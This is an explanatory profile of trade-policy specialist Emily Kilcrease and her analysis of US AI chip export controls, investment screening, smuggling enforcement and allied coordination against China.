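# Emily Kilcrease on export controls, investment screening and AI economic security

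## Who is Emily Kilcrease, and which policy tools does her work concern?

Emily Kilcrease is an American specialist in trade and investment policy who directs the energy, economics and security programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. She writes about how the United States should use its economic power against rivals, above all China, and she treats AI as a contest over chips, capital and technical know-how. She favours restrictions that target particular technologies, are adopted together with allies and are run by a government able to enforce them. In *Challenging China's Trade Practices* (2022), her written testimony to a congressional commission, she argued that such restrictions work well when officials keep to a bounded definition of national security risk, and warned that the danger of protectionism grows as they move away from it.

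### Career

According to *Emily Kilcrease*, her staff biography at the think tank CNAS, Kilcrease began as a civil servant at the Department of the Interior, working on trade and environment policy. She later oversaw the Commerce Department's work on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in US businesses for security risks. The Treasury chairs the committee, and Commerce is one of several member departments.

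She next became a director for international trade, investment and development at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy. There she launched the interagency effort that led to the BUILD Act, the 2018 law that created a US agency to finance private projects in poorer countries. This work dealt with US financing abroad rather than the screening of foreign investment in the United States, which had been the subject of her CFIUS work.

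She then became a deputy assistant US trade representative, the senior career official for the trade office's work on CFIUS. Congress had expanded the committee's jurisdiction in 2018, and Kilcrease took a lead role in drafting the regulations to implement the new law, focusing on deals that involve critical technology or sensitive personal data. Those provisions now strongly affect whether a Chinese investor can take a small stake in an American AI start-up without a security review.

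At the trade office she also worked on negotiating and enforcing the Phase One trade agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020. Among other things, China promised to stop forcing foreign firms to hand over technology. Two years later Kilcrease told the commission that such promises were hard to enforce, because the US government often learned of a violation only if the injured company reported it, and companies operating in China kept quiet for fear of retaliation. She expected little from further direct negotiation and concluded that the United States would have to rely more on defensive measures, which do not need China's consent. Her work on the agreement probably contributed to her preference for controls over negotiation.

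At CNAS she has written about economic pressure as a tool of foreign policy. She has also developed ways of wargaming economic conflict, according to the author's note in her *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026). CNAS still listed her as programme director in June 2026, beside an article that featured her, Babcock's *Anthropic and Government Face off Again over AI* (2026). In November she and her colleague Vivek Chilukuri published a commentary, listed among CNAS's *Featured Reports*, that called the scandal at the chip designer Nvidia a wake-up call for Congress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. The company had reinstated him by the end of the month, as Bangura reported in *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs* (2026).

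### CNAS and its donors

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who have both held senior posts in Democratic administrations, founded CNAS in 2007. It describes itself as independent and bipartisan. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 45 to 50 full-time employees and a budget of $13.6 million for the 2023 fiscal year. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so its reports are evidence of Kilcrease's views only if she wrote or co-wrote them, and those she co-wrote reflect views she shared with her co-authors. In *Principles and Policy Options for Designing Better Investment Barriers* (2024), her January 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, she said she was testifying in a personal capacity, although CNAS employed her.

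Technology companies are among the think tank's largest donors. CNAS's published donor list for October 2023 to September 2024 puts Amazon and Microsoft in the top band, at $500,000 or more each, and Google in the next, at $250,000 to $499,999. Nvidia, Meta, Qualcomm and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' lobby, each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Intel and Palantir each gave at least $50,000, and Apple and Scale AI each gave at least $25,000. Other donors with a stake in AI and chip policy include Open Philanthropy, a foundation in the top band that has funded a good deal of AI safety research, and Taiwan's representative office in the United States, which gave at least $100,000.

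In return, companies at some levels of CNAS's corporate partnership programme can request two private briefings a year with its experts. The staff list for Kilcrease's own programme in CNAS's *Energy, Economics & Security* has also included Michael Greenwald, an Amazon Web Services executive, as an adjunct senior fellow.

The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, has accused CNAS of apparent conflicts of interest, chiefly over money from weapons makers. It asked whether companies fund such think tanks because they already agree with them, or whether the think tanks come to reflect their funders' views. CNAS responded that it publishes its donor list and keeps sole control over its research. The list is of little help in judging whether donors influenced Kilcrease's work, because it does not break gifts down by programme. The interests of the chip companies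 on it also do not fully match her views, since Nvidia loses sales when the government tightens the export controls that she has asked it to strengthen. The funding is a reason to check her arguments with some care, but it does not show that anyone bought them.

### Three tools and one imagined company

Suppose a company in Shanghai that trains large language models wants to buy several thousand advanced chips, acquire a stake in a Californian start-up, and raise money from an American venture capital fund. US law deals with each plan through a separate policy tool, and much of Kilcrease's writing on these tools concerns the differences between them.

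AI chips are advanced processors that developers need to train and run AI models. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of them. The computing power the chips supply is called compute. Sales to China fall under export controls. These rules require a government licence, which may be refused, before listed goods, software or technology can go to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the controls on dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers shipments out of the United States, later shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country.

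The seller needs the licence, so the Shanghai company may never deal with BIS at all. Whether its order goes through depends first on the chip. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said that the Trump administration still meant to keep the most advanced American chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line, out of China. But the rules for weaker chips have changed. The government blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and later allowed them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the disagreement behind such reversals, in which some want to loosen controls so that Chinese firms keep relying on American suppliers, and others reply that sales would fill gaps in what China can make for itself.

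Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US items without a licence. If the Shanghai company were on the list, perhaps for supplying the Chinese military, American firms would need a licence to send it even many ordinary products that its neighbours could buy freely. BIS added the telecommunications company Huawei to the list in 2019.

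The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, tools or software. On paper, this prevents the company from avoiding the controls by buying abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and a dealer in Singapore might offer a batch that has never been in the United States. Since advanced chip factories almost everywhere depend on some American machines or design software, the rule covers most of the world's supply. BIS used it against Huawei in 2020 and applied it to advanced chips bound for China in 2022.

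The rule has force because of a chokepoint, which is a product or service that a rival needs and that one country, or a few cooperating countries, can withhold. Chipmaking equipment is the usual example. Dutch and Japanese firms make much of it alongside American ones, which shows why allies matter so much in Kilcrease's work. Kilcrease explained in 2022 that the US system prioritizes controls that several governments have agreed on, because over the long term these are more effective than controls that one country imposes alone. She also noted that the US government had begun to act alone more often.

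In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule meant to close a loophole in the chip rules. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes it as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

The stake in the Californian start-up is a matter for CFIUS. If the Shanghai company wanted to take control, the committee could review the purchase whatever the start-up made. It can ask for changes that reduce the risk, and the president can block a deal. Under the 2018 reforms, CFIUS can also review a minority investment of the kind venture capitalists make, but only if the start-up does sensitive work and the deal gives the foreign investor certain rights. Kilcrease listed the rights that count: a board seat, access to technical information that is not public, or a part in important decisions. A minority investor who receives none of these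 generally stays outside the committee's jurisdiction.

For a technology company, the test of sensitive work leans on export controls. In Kilcrease's phrase, they serve as a "gating function" for CFIUS jurisdiction over venture investments. A decision by BIS to control a technology therefore also widens the set of start-ups whose foreign investors CFIUS can examine, and a technology that BIS has left alone may leave a start-up exposed. (Holding sensitive personal data about Americans can bring a company within reach as well.)

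Kilcrease noted that four years after Congress extended CFIUS to venture deals, Chinese venture investment in the United States was still at roughly its old level. One possible reason was that much of the money went into fields with few export controls, such as biotechnology. The other was that investors were writing their contracts to avoid the rights that trigger a review. She regarded the second as a good outcome, since a start-up that takes Chinese money on those terms is less likely to give the investor its technology along with the shares. Total investment is therefore a poor measure of whether the screening works.

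For a long time, neither export controls nor CFIUS review applied to an American venture fund investing in China. The fund needs no export licence because it ships no chips and hands over no blueprints, and CFIUS has nothing to review because no foreigner is buying into an American business. In 2022 Kilcrease called this a gap in US law and asked Congress for a "targeted set of new outbound investment controls" to fill it. Such controls prohibit certain US investments in foreign technology companies or require the investor to notify the government of them.

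The Treasury issued its final rule on such investments in October 2024, under an executive order. It covers AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. The purpose of the Shanghai company's models and the amount of computation used to train them determine whether the fund may back the company and whether it must tell the Treasury. Some people in the investment industry and Congress opposed restricting such investments. In the House Financial Services Committee's *McHenry Statement on Treasury's Outbound Investment Final Rule* (2024), Republican chairman Patrick McHenry remarked that Xi Jinping was the best-known advocate of restricting American investment in China.

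In the same testimony, Kilcrease explained that all three tools are limited to governing whether a particular transaction may go ahead, and have little to do with its commercial terms. If an American firm gives a Chinese partner technology that it may lawfully export, as a condition of entering the Chinese market, it breaks no export control, even if the terms are bad. She therefore saw these tools as only part of the answer to China's industrial policy and wanted other measures for complaints with no link to national security.

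### Main reports and hearings

Kilcrease has testified most often before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. The list below leaves out her testimony to the Senate Banking Committee and her shorter commentaries.

- December 2021: *Containing Crisis*, a CNAS report on economic coercion during geopolitical crises, with Rachel Ziemba and Emily Jin.
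- 14 April 2022: her first appearance before the commission, at a hearing on China's trade practices and the interests of US workers, farmers, producers and innovators. She spoke on the panel about innovation, technology and intellectual property; her subject was export controls, investment screening and cooperation on both with Europe and other allies.
- September 2022: *Sand in the Silicon*, on the design of outbound investment controls, with Sarah Bauerle Danzman, published by the Atlantic Council and CNAS.
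- April 2023: a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on China's pursuit of defence technologies and what it means for export controls and investment screening.
- 30 January 2024: *Principles and Policy Options for Designing Better Investment Barriers*, testimony to a House Financial Services subcommittee.
- 23 May 2024: *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, testimony to the commission.
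- April 2026: *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a CNAS report that draws nine principles for the use of economic pressure from 20 historical and continuing cases.

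## Does she think US chip controls have slowed China's AI?

Kilcrease thinks the controls have slowed China's AI, mainly by holding back its ability to make advanced chips, but she leaves open how long the effect will last. In her April 2026 study, *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, she rated the chip controls an overall "success", but wrote that they have "arguably worked" by short-term, narrow measures, while their enforcement and durability remain in doubt.

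### The rating and what it measures

The study's 20 cases range from the Cuban embargo to tariffs on European allies. Kilcrease calls the chip case "ecosystem controls" because Washington denied key AI and chip technology to every user in China, not only military ones. She starts the case in 2020, when BIS added SMIC, China's most important chip manufacturer, to the Entity List. For every case she asked whether the United States had achieved its stated goal, and counted five successes, six mixed results and nine failures. She consulted other specialists, some at a workshop, but the ratings are her own judgements and follow no formula.

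Four of the cases are attempts at technology denial, which means withholding technology to limit a rival's military options over the long term, without expecting the rival to change its policy. Of the four, she rates only the chip controls a success. She rates the results of Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc and US restrictions on Chinese telecommunications companies as mixed, and the export controls on Russia after 2022 as a failure.

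She also marked each case on 11 criteria that specialists often associate with effective pressure. The overall rating is not the sum of these marks, and the chip controls would hardly pass if it were.

| Criterion | Kilcrease's mark for the AI and chip controls |
|---|---|
| Clear and realistic goals | Met |
| Military force | Ruled out |
| Chokepoint | The US and its partners control it |
| Relief in return for changed behaviour | No link |
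| Effect on China's political incentives | None, or counterproductive |
| Alignment of allies | Partial |
| Countries outside the alliance | Some suppliers remain outside |
| Implementation | Problems reduced the effect |
| International legitimacy | Some support |
| Cost to the US economy | Negative but manageable |
| Systemic effects | High |

Kilcrease gives the chip controls her top mark only for their goals and the chokepoint. She gives little weight to their low marks for force, relief and political incentives, which matter when Washington wants to coerce a government into changing course. Their high rating for systemic effects is harder to dismiss. She uses that term for lasting reactions that weaken American leverage in future, in this case China's drive to do without American technology. None of the other four cases she counts as successes has a high rating for systemic effects.

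Whether the controls have succeeded depends on their goal, which Kilcrease describes in two ways. When she compares the cases, she says the goal is to delay technological development in a highly capable economy. In the case study itself, she says that US policy at the end of Trump's first term aimed to prevent China from developing the ability to make advanced chips. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists similar aims for the October 2022 controls: to impair Chinese AI by cutting off high-end chips, and to stop China from making such chips or the equipment for them. A gap of several years is a success if the aim is delay, but 2026 is too early to judge the controls if the aim is prevention.

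Kilcrease said less about results when the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 17 October 2023. In staff reactions that CNAS (2023) published that day, she recalled that the original controls had looked aggressive and risky, partly because the United States was acting alone. She said the new rules had more support from allies and closed more legal loopholes. But she warned that access to cloud computing was still unresolved, and that the controls, though justified on security grounds, made it harder for the US to compete globally. She also expected China to seek dominance in older "legacy" chips, which her 2026 study lists among China's sources of leverage.

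### Evidence of delay

Her best evidence is about chipmaking machines. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits on silicon using light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines, and American officials persuaded the Dutch government to keep them out of China. Kilcrease cites press reports of a Chinese project to build one with former ASML employees, heavy state support and help from Huawei. On an optimistic estimate, the project's prototypes could produce working chips by 2030. Machines that make the best chips reliably and in volume could take longer, and China would also have to reproduce ASML's supply chain, in which many parts each have a single Western maker. Kilcrease concludes that China would probably need more than a decade to replace ASML's machines.

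She does not say when the decade begins. It ends in the early 2030s if counted from about 2020, or the later 2030s if counted from her study. Either way the delay is long, and the reasoning is fairly secure, because Chinese manufacturers would have bought the machines if the Dutch had let them. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article that Kilcrease lists among her key sources, Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno cite observers who report other damage to Chinese chip manufacturing: equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and limited yields of usable chips.

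All of this concerns delays in making chips. Chinese AI developers can also use chips they bought before the rules changed, rented abroad or obtained from smugglers, so the lack of EUV machines does not by itself show how far their AI has fallen behind.

Two Chinese products seem to be evidence against her view. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Lower nanometre figures mean newer generations of manufacturing technology, and the controls should have put this generation almost out of SMIC's reach. Analysts thought SMIC had used stockpiled equipment and found new ways to work with machines just below the control thresholds, probably at higher cost, lower quality and smaller scale.

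In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that seemed comparable to those of the leading American laboratories. DeepSeek had powerful American chips, some of which it obtained through gaps in the rules. It may also have violated OpenAI's policy by training its model on an OpenAI model's output, a technique called distillation.

Kilcrease replies that neither product shows that the controls failed, because Chinese firms with direct, legal access to Western technology would probably have advanced faster. This is plausible for DeepSeek, since a developer with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. But DeepSeek is a weak test of tight controls, because Chinese developers could still buy good chips legally for a year after the controls began in October 2022. As CSIS (2025) noted in a separate report, Nvidia went on selling China slightly slower chips, which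 BIS itself considered "nearly comparable" for training AI models.

The argument is harder to settle in Huawei's case. If Taiwan's factories had been free to supply it, Huawei would surely have had a better phone chip sooner, but SMIC might have lost the customer that gave it a reason to master 7-nanometre production. Legal access could have sped up Chinese products and slowed Chinese chipmaking, and Kilcrease's counterfactual does not separate these two effects. The counterfactual is also hard to refute, because whatever China achieves, one can reply that it would have achieved more without the controls. Elsewhere in the study she urges officials to decide in advance what would count as failure, but she does not do this for the chip controls.

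### Did the controls create customers for Chinese suppliers?

The same uncertainty affects the dispute over indigenisation, China's effort to replace foreign technology with its own. Supporters of the controls say Beijing had committed itself to this before the controls began, citing Made in China 2025, a state plan to dominate critical technologies, and the government money behind it. In their view, the controls delayed China and added little to its determination. As recent evidence, Kilcrease notes that Beijing kept developing its own suppliers even when the second Trump administration eased controls on certain AI chips, hoping to keep China "addicted" to American technology.

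The opposing argument is that private Chinese firms, competing fiercely at home, still preferred the better American products until the controls took that choice away. On this view, the controls also made American suppliers look unreliable, even where no rule yet applied. Kilcrease accepts much of this and calls indigenisation a commercial imperative as well as a political one.

Industry experts worry especially about "learning by doing". To develop a new chip, its designer, the factory, the toolmakers and the software suppliers must work closely together. Chinese toolmakers that customers used to ignore can now join that work and improve their products. Kilcrease reports a surge of new Chinese firms in chipmaking tools and design software but describes the evidence as anecdotal.

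Both sides could be right, because the controls may delay the most advanced chips for a decade while also giving Chinese makers of simpler equipment the customers they lacked. Kilcrease does not claim to know which effect will matter more.

The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that China accounts for nearly a third of the sector's revenue. Critics of the controls also fear that lost sales there will start a "death spiral" in which Chinese suppliers displace American ones, even in older chips that no rule restricts, and American firms can no longer afford the research that keeps them ahead. Kilcrease answers that an initial analysis found research spending at the affected firms still robust. But she attributes this largely to worldwide demand for AI, which can hide the effect of losing the Chinese market while it lasts. She also notes that China now suppresses sales of American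 chips itself, so dependence on Chinese revenue may be more of a weakness than an opportunity.

Some critics in 2026 disagree with Kilcrease less than they seem to. In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), Charles Wessner grants that controls can delay China's technological progress but argues that they cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wants targeted restrictions together with sustained investment in American innovation. Kilcrease said in 2023 that controls address only one part of the problem, so the two differ mostly in emphasis.

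Imran Khalid is more hostile in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), citing an analysis that found China's chipmaking equipment sector far more mature than seemed plausible a few years ago. Khalid adds that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen to produce 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale, perhaps as early as 2026. These developments suggest that the small volumes and high costs Kilcrease describes may be temporary. They are still consistent with a long delay in EUV, since SMIC has already made 7-nanometre chips without it.

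A second article, Khalid's *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), cites a survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China. Among firms with long licence delays, 82 per cent said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. These firms want faster licences, and their products include much more than AI chips. The figure is a good argument against licensing goods that China can easily buy elsewhere. Kilcrease would probably agree, since she attributes the failure of the Russia controls to the lack of a real chokepoint.

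The case for selling China more chips has also lost support. Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers felt misled by the argument that sales would hold back China's own industry (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, 2026). She said Chinese companies had obtained and copied leading technology.

### Smuggling, rented chips and weak enforcement

Kilcrease regards enforcement as a serious weakness. She thinks the approach has been difficult to carry out rather than "faulty in theory." Smugglers move chips through chains of suppliers and shell companies, in shipments often worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One analyst she cites noted that a single shipment was often worth more than double what BIS spends on enforcement in a year. The bureau's budget stayed largely flat for years, even as the bureau took on the export controls against Russia.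 Nvidia responds that it complies with the rules and that smuggled chips are less useful without its technical support.

She finds the reports about TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, perhaps more worrying. She describes it as the only company that can make cutting-edge AI chips, so the chokepoint works only if TSMC complies. Reports in 2024 alleged that it was still making chips for Huawei, which TSMC denied. The US relies on TSMC for its own chips and could not easily punish it, so the Biden administration instead told chip factories to check their customers more carefully. The problem continued after that administration ended. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says that the government did not fully enforce Biden-era restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. The government reimposed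 them in November 2026.

By then the Nvidia scandal had made smuggling a public issue. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls.

Senators pressed Huang on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought AI chips worth billions of dollars, and he said he had not known that it was diverting chips. According to McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, Megaspeed passed to a newly formed Singaporean owner three weeks after the Commerce Department blocked AI chip sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Four days later, in November 2023, it became a certified Nvidia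 cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it won a commitment from China's Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Because it was Singaporean on paper, its suppliers needed no licence. If McGuire's account is right, the October 2023 rules that Kilcrease praised for closing legal ways round the controls left a fairly simple one open.

Huang did not say how many chips went to Megaspeed. McGuire thinks the most important purpose of the hearings was to find out how many reached China or Chinese shell companies, and that number is also needed to assess Kilcrease's rating. Her rating would still hold if a few thousand chips had been diverted, but several hundred thousand would suggest that Chinese developers had obtained much of the computing power that the controls were supposed to deny them. The committee has authorised a subpoena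 for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Chinese firms could also get computing power without smuggling chips. In 2009 BIS advised that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing power over the internet, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent Chinese developers chips that nobody could lawfully ship to China without a licence. This was the cloud problem that Kilcrease had raised in October 2023.

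BIS acted three years later, on 16 November 2026. Under the new rule, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing capacity, or very roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, McGuire notes, and it formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme. The knowledge test leaves room for dispute, because a seller can still say, as Huang did, that it did not know what a customer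 was doing.

Kilcrease attributes much of the enforcement problem to a lack of resources. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) instead accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. The history of the cloud gap gives their view some support, because BIS kept the gap open through its own reading of the law, and a larger budget would not have closed it.

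### The 50 per cent rule and rare earths

Closing a gap in the controls can also create problems. The Entity List does not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries, so a subsidiary could lawfully receive technology that its parent could not. US financial sanctions, by contrast, extend to any company in which a sanctioned party holds at least 50 per cent. In autumn 2025 the Trump administration announced the same rule for the Entity List, which Kilcrease says could have brought more than 20,000 Chinese entities under the restrictions.

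China retaliated in October with sweeping global controls on rare earths, which are used in products from consumer goods to fighter jets. China dominates the supply and could have crippled the American economy by cutting it off. Trump and Xi met that autumn, and both governments rolled back export controls. The 50 per cent rule was still on hold when Kilcrease published her study in April 2026.

She infers that technology denial may last longer if Washington keeps it below the level that would provoke a strong Chinese response. Beijing has now shown that it will use its hold on rare earths, and she sees this as a hard new constraint on American policy. China also has leverage because it dominates mainstream chips, chip packaging and the final assembly of electronics.

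The advice is sensible but difficult to apply, because nobody knows where the threshold lies. Beijing held back in October 2022, when the United States cut China off from its best AI chips, but three years later it threatened the world's supply of rare earths after the United States changed how an existing list treats subsidiaries. By then the two countries were in a tariff war and China had built up its own tools of economic pressure. The threshold probably depends on the state of relations at least as much as on the measure itself.

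The advice also conflicts with her wish for stronger enforcement, since the 50 per cent rule was an attempt to close a gap she identifies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the current choice as between deal-making with Beijing and robust enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely. The November rule may be an example, since it reaches companies through their Chinese parents, much as the 50 per cent rule would have, but covers only advanced computing. Congress could soon go further. By the end of the year, McGuire expects it to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the generation before EUV.

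## Who does she think should get American AI chips, and on what terms?

Kilcrease opposes the Trump administration's decision to let China buy more advanced AI chips, and she wants allies to withhold the same technology from China that the United States does. She has been less definite about how many chips friendly countries should get. She complains on their behalf that the United States asked them to join a policy and then began bargaining it away.

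### Why the controls need the Netherlands and Japan

If Washington forbids American toolmakers to sell a Shanghai chip factory a machine that etches circuits into silicon, the factory can turn to Tokyo Electron in Japan. The American firm loses the sale and China still gets the machine. Trade specialists call this backfilling. The most advanced lithography machines come from ASML, a Dutch company, so the United States has no seller of its own to restrict. Controls on chipmaking equipment therefore work only while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all maintain them.

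When the Biden administration introduced its chip controls in October 2022, no other country had agreed to match them. Kilcrease called this a "risky gamble" in War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), because Washington was giving up leverage it might have used later in return for damaging China's technology now. She expected the controls to work at first, since American firms dominated chipmaking tools and the design of AI processors. She was much less confident about the longer term, because foreign firms would have a strong commercial reason to sell China what American firms no longer could. She advised officials to seek matching controls first on the most important chokepoints and wherever foreign firms were most likely to replace American suppliers.

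The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted export controls in 2023 without naming China as the target. In *Choking on Export Controls?* (July 2025), Kilcrease called their alignment with the United States a political success because three countries had imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the established export-control bodies, to deal with a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill the Biden administration had built up, partly through cooperation against Russia.

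But she also called it "a single tactical victory", because Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American control. The United States, for example, stops its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories, and the other two do not. This is a sizeable gap, because an engineer's know-how can help a new factory as much as another machine.

Her April 2026 study gives a harsher account of how the agreement came about. It describes a mix of "diplomatic cajoling" and an implied or explicit threat that Washington would apply its own rules to Dutch and Japanese firms if their governments refused. Both accounts can be true, but partners who joined partly under threat have less reason to stay once the threat weakens.

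The study also examines CoCom, the group through which the United States and its allies withheld strategic technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Kilcrease concludes from this history that allies tolerate American rules that reach into their own economies only when they share the strategy behind them. They share the American strategy toward China only in part. They worry about China's military, but most depend on trade more than the United States does, and none wanted a complete economic break.

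Biden officials tried to offer reassurance with the phrase "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Kilcrease replies that those technologies were also likely to matter most commercially, and that the list kept growing. The October 2022 rules nearly forced Taiwanese and South Korean companies to shut their factories in China before Washington granted exemptions. One version of the foreign direct product rule forbids TSMC to make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers.

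Lind and Mastanduno draw gloomier lessons from the same history in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They argue that control lists grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. They also argue that CoCom did not stop Moscow from getting key technologies. Kilcrease accepts this last point, since she thinks complete denial is practically impossible and that imposing costs and delays is still worthwhile. The growth of control lists is a more awkward problem for her, because closing each new gap in the chip controls means asking allies to accept a longer list.

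Washington also cannot simply return to a large standing group. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, which has begun to block proposals that members would once have accepted, according to an article in Just Security (2025). That leaves small coalitions, which depend heavily on trust in the United States.

Kilcrease thought allies' trust was eroding by August 2025, when the administration was relaxing controls on an Nvidia chip during trade talks with Beijing. Washington had traditionally treated national security controls as non-negotiable. If she were Japan or the Netherlands, she said, "I'm really questioning what the U.S. strategy is" (Export Compliance Daily, *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China*, 2025). She was presenting the results of a CNAS trade wargame in which the teams playing other countries "froze" their efforts to depend less on China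 once the American team stopped pushing. Those results reflect the players' judgments during the game, and Kilcrease left open how far real governments would behave the same way.

The administration's stated policy on allies agreed with her view. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for pressing them to match American controls and not to supply what those controls block, as David Feith noted in his Hudson Institute testimony. But by June 2026 he judged that the administration had not yet carried out these policies.

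### A club for older chips

Kilcrease has a more detailed plan for cooperation on mature chips, the older kinds used throughout the economy, including in critical infrastructure and defence. This plan concerns whose chips America and its partners should buy. China has roughly doubled its capacity to make mature chips since 2015 and accounts for more than half of planned expansion worldwide. Kilcrease and Gertz (2026), in *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations*, link part of this growth to the export controls, saying that China gave priority to older chips because it could not expand production of leading-edge ones.

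She and Geoffrey Gertz, a CNAS colleague, proposed to the US Trade Representative that countries form a binding "chips club". Members would keep Chinese mature chips out of government purchases but leave those purchases open to one another. They would put a common tariff on Chinese chips and admit each other's chips tariff-free. They would also need legal powers to block risky Chinese chips from critical infrastructure and to restrict investment in Chinese mature-chip production. A member that subsidised a chip factory would have to notify the others, which could impose duties on the factory's chips if it did not.

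The tariff is the most important part, because governments directly buy only about 1 per cent of chips. It is also the hardest to run. The United States already charges a 50 per cent tariff on Chinese semiconductors, but this has little effect because most of them arrive inside other products. A washing machine assembled in Vietnam may contain a Chinese chip that customs never sees. Kilcrease and Gertz would therefore tax the chips inside imported products, either on their assessed value or at a fixed amount per chip. They admit this would be technically complex. Manufacturers would have to trace cheap components through several layers of suppliers.

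Kilcrease and Gertz base their case for a club on its members' combined buying power. The United States has about 8 per cent of the world's capacity for making mature chips, a share they expect to reach only 10 per cent by 2032, so it cannot soon supply itself. But they put the American share of final chip consumption at 25 per cent and the EU's at 20 per cent, and say that with Japan and other allied markets the club would hold a "strong majority". The American and EU shares total 45 per cent, so that majority depends on who else joins. Europe's "Buy Europe" efforts could also hinder the club, though Kilcrease and Gertz hope that access to a larger market would make those efforts less appealing.

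The proposal does not list export controls among the members' commitments. An earlier CNAS submission, *Semiconductor Imports and U.S. National Security* (2025), recommended a chip agreement that would align export controls, tariffs and investment screening. Leaving export controls out probably makes a deal easier to sign, but it also means the club would not settle the dispute over chipmaking equipment.

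### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last week in office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by their access to American AI chips. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and Taiwan, could buy the chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused them. Most other countries were in the middle tier, and each faced a cap equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027.

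The exceptions mattered as much as the caps. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the middle tier. A Polish university that wanted 1,000 chips could have used a licence exception for orders of up to about 1,700 a year, and those chips would not have counted towards the national cap. A Polish cloud company that wanted 20,000 would have needed a licence, and its order would have used two-fifths of the cap. The company could avoid this by meeting strict security standards and winning approval as a trusted buyer, which would give it a much larger allowance of its own. An American company such as Microsoft could seek a broader form of trusted status and build data centres in Poland outside the cap. In return, it had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

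Kilcrease discussed the rule two weeks after its release in a CNAS podcast, *Implications for Partners of the AI Diffusion Framework with Emily Kilcrease* (2025), which covered its effects on American partners and whether it might become a model for later economic security measures. In her 2026 study, she explains that the administration set the caps because a country's total computing power strongly affects how quickly it can develop AI, and it explicitly wanted to keep a large share of that power at home. She calls the caps controversial and notes that even allies would have faced new limits. That was true of Poland, but much less so of the eighteen favoured partners. She neither endorses nor rejects the rule in the study.

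The case for worldwide licensing looks better after the Nvidia scandal than it did in early 2025. Singapore was in the middle tier, and a buyer there spending billions of dollars on chips would soon have reached the cap or had to satisfy BIS about its security. The main objection is that caps give friendly governments a reason to look for a supplier without them, and that supplier could eventually be Chinese. Kilcrease's own lesson from CoCom supports this objection, because many of the capped countries had no part in the strategy that the caps served.

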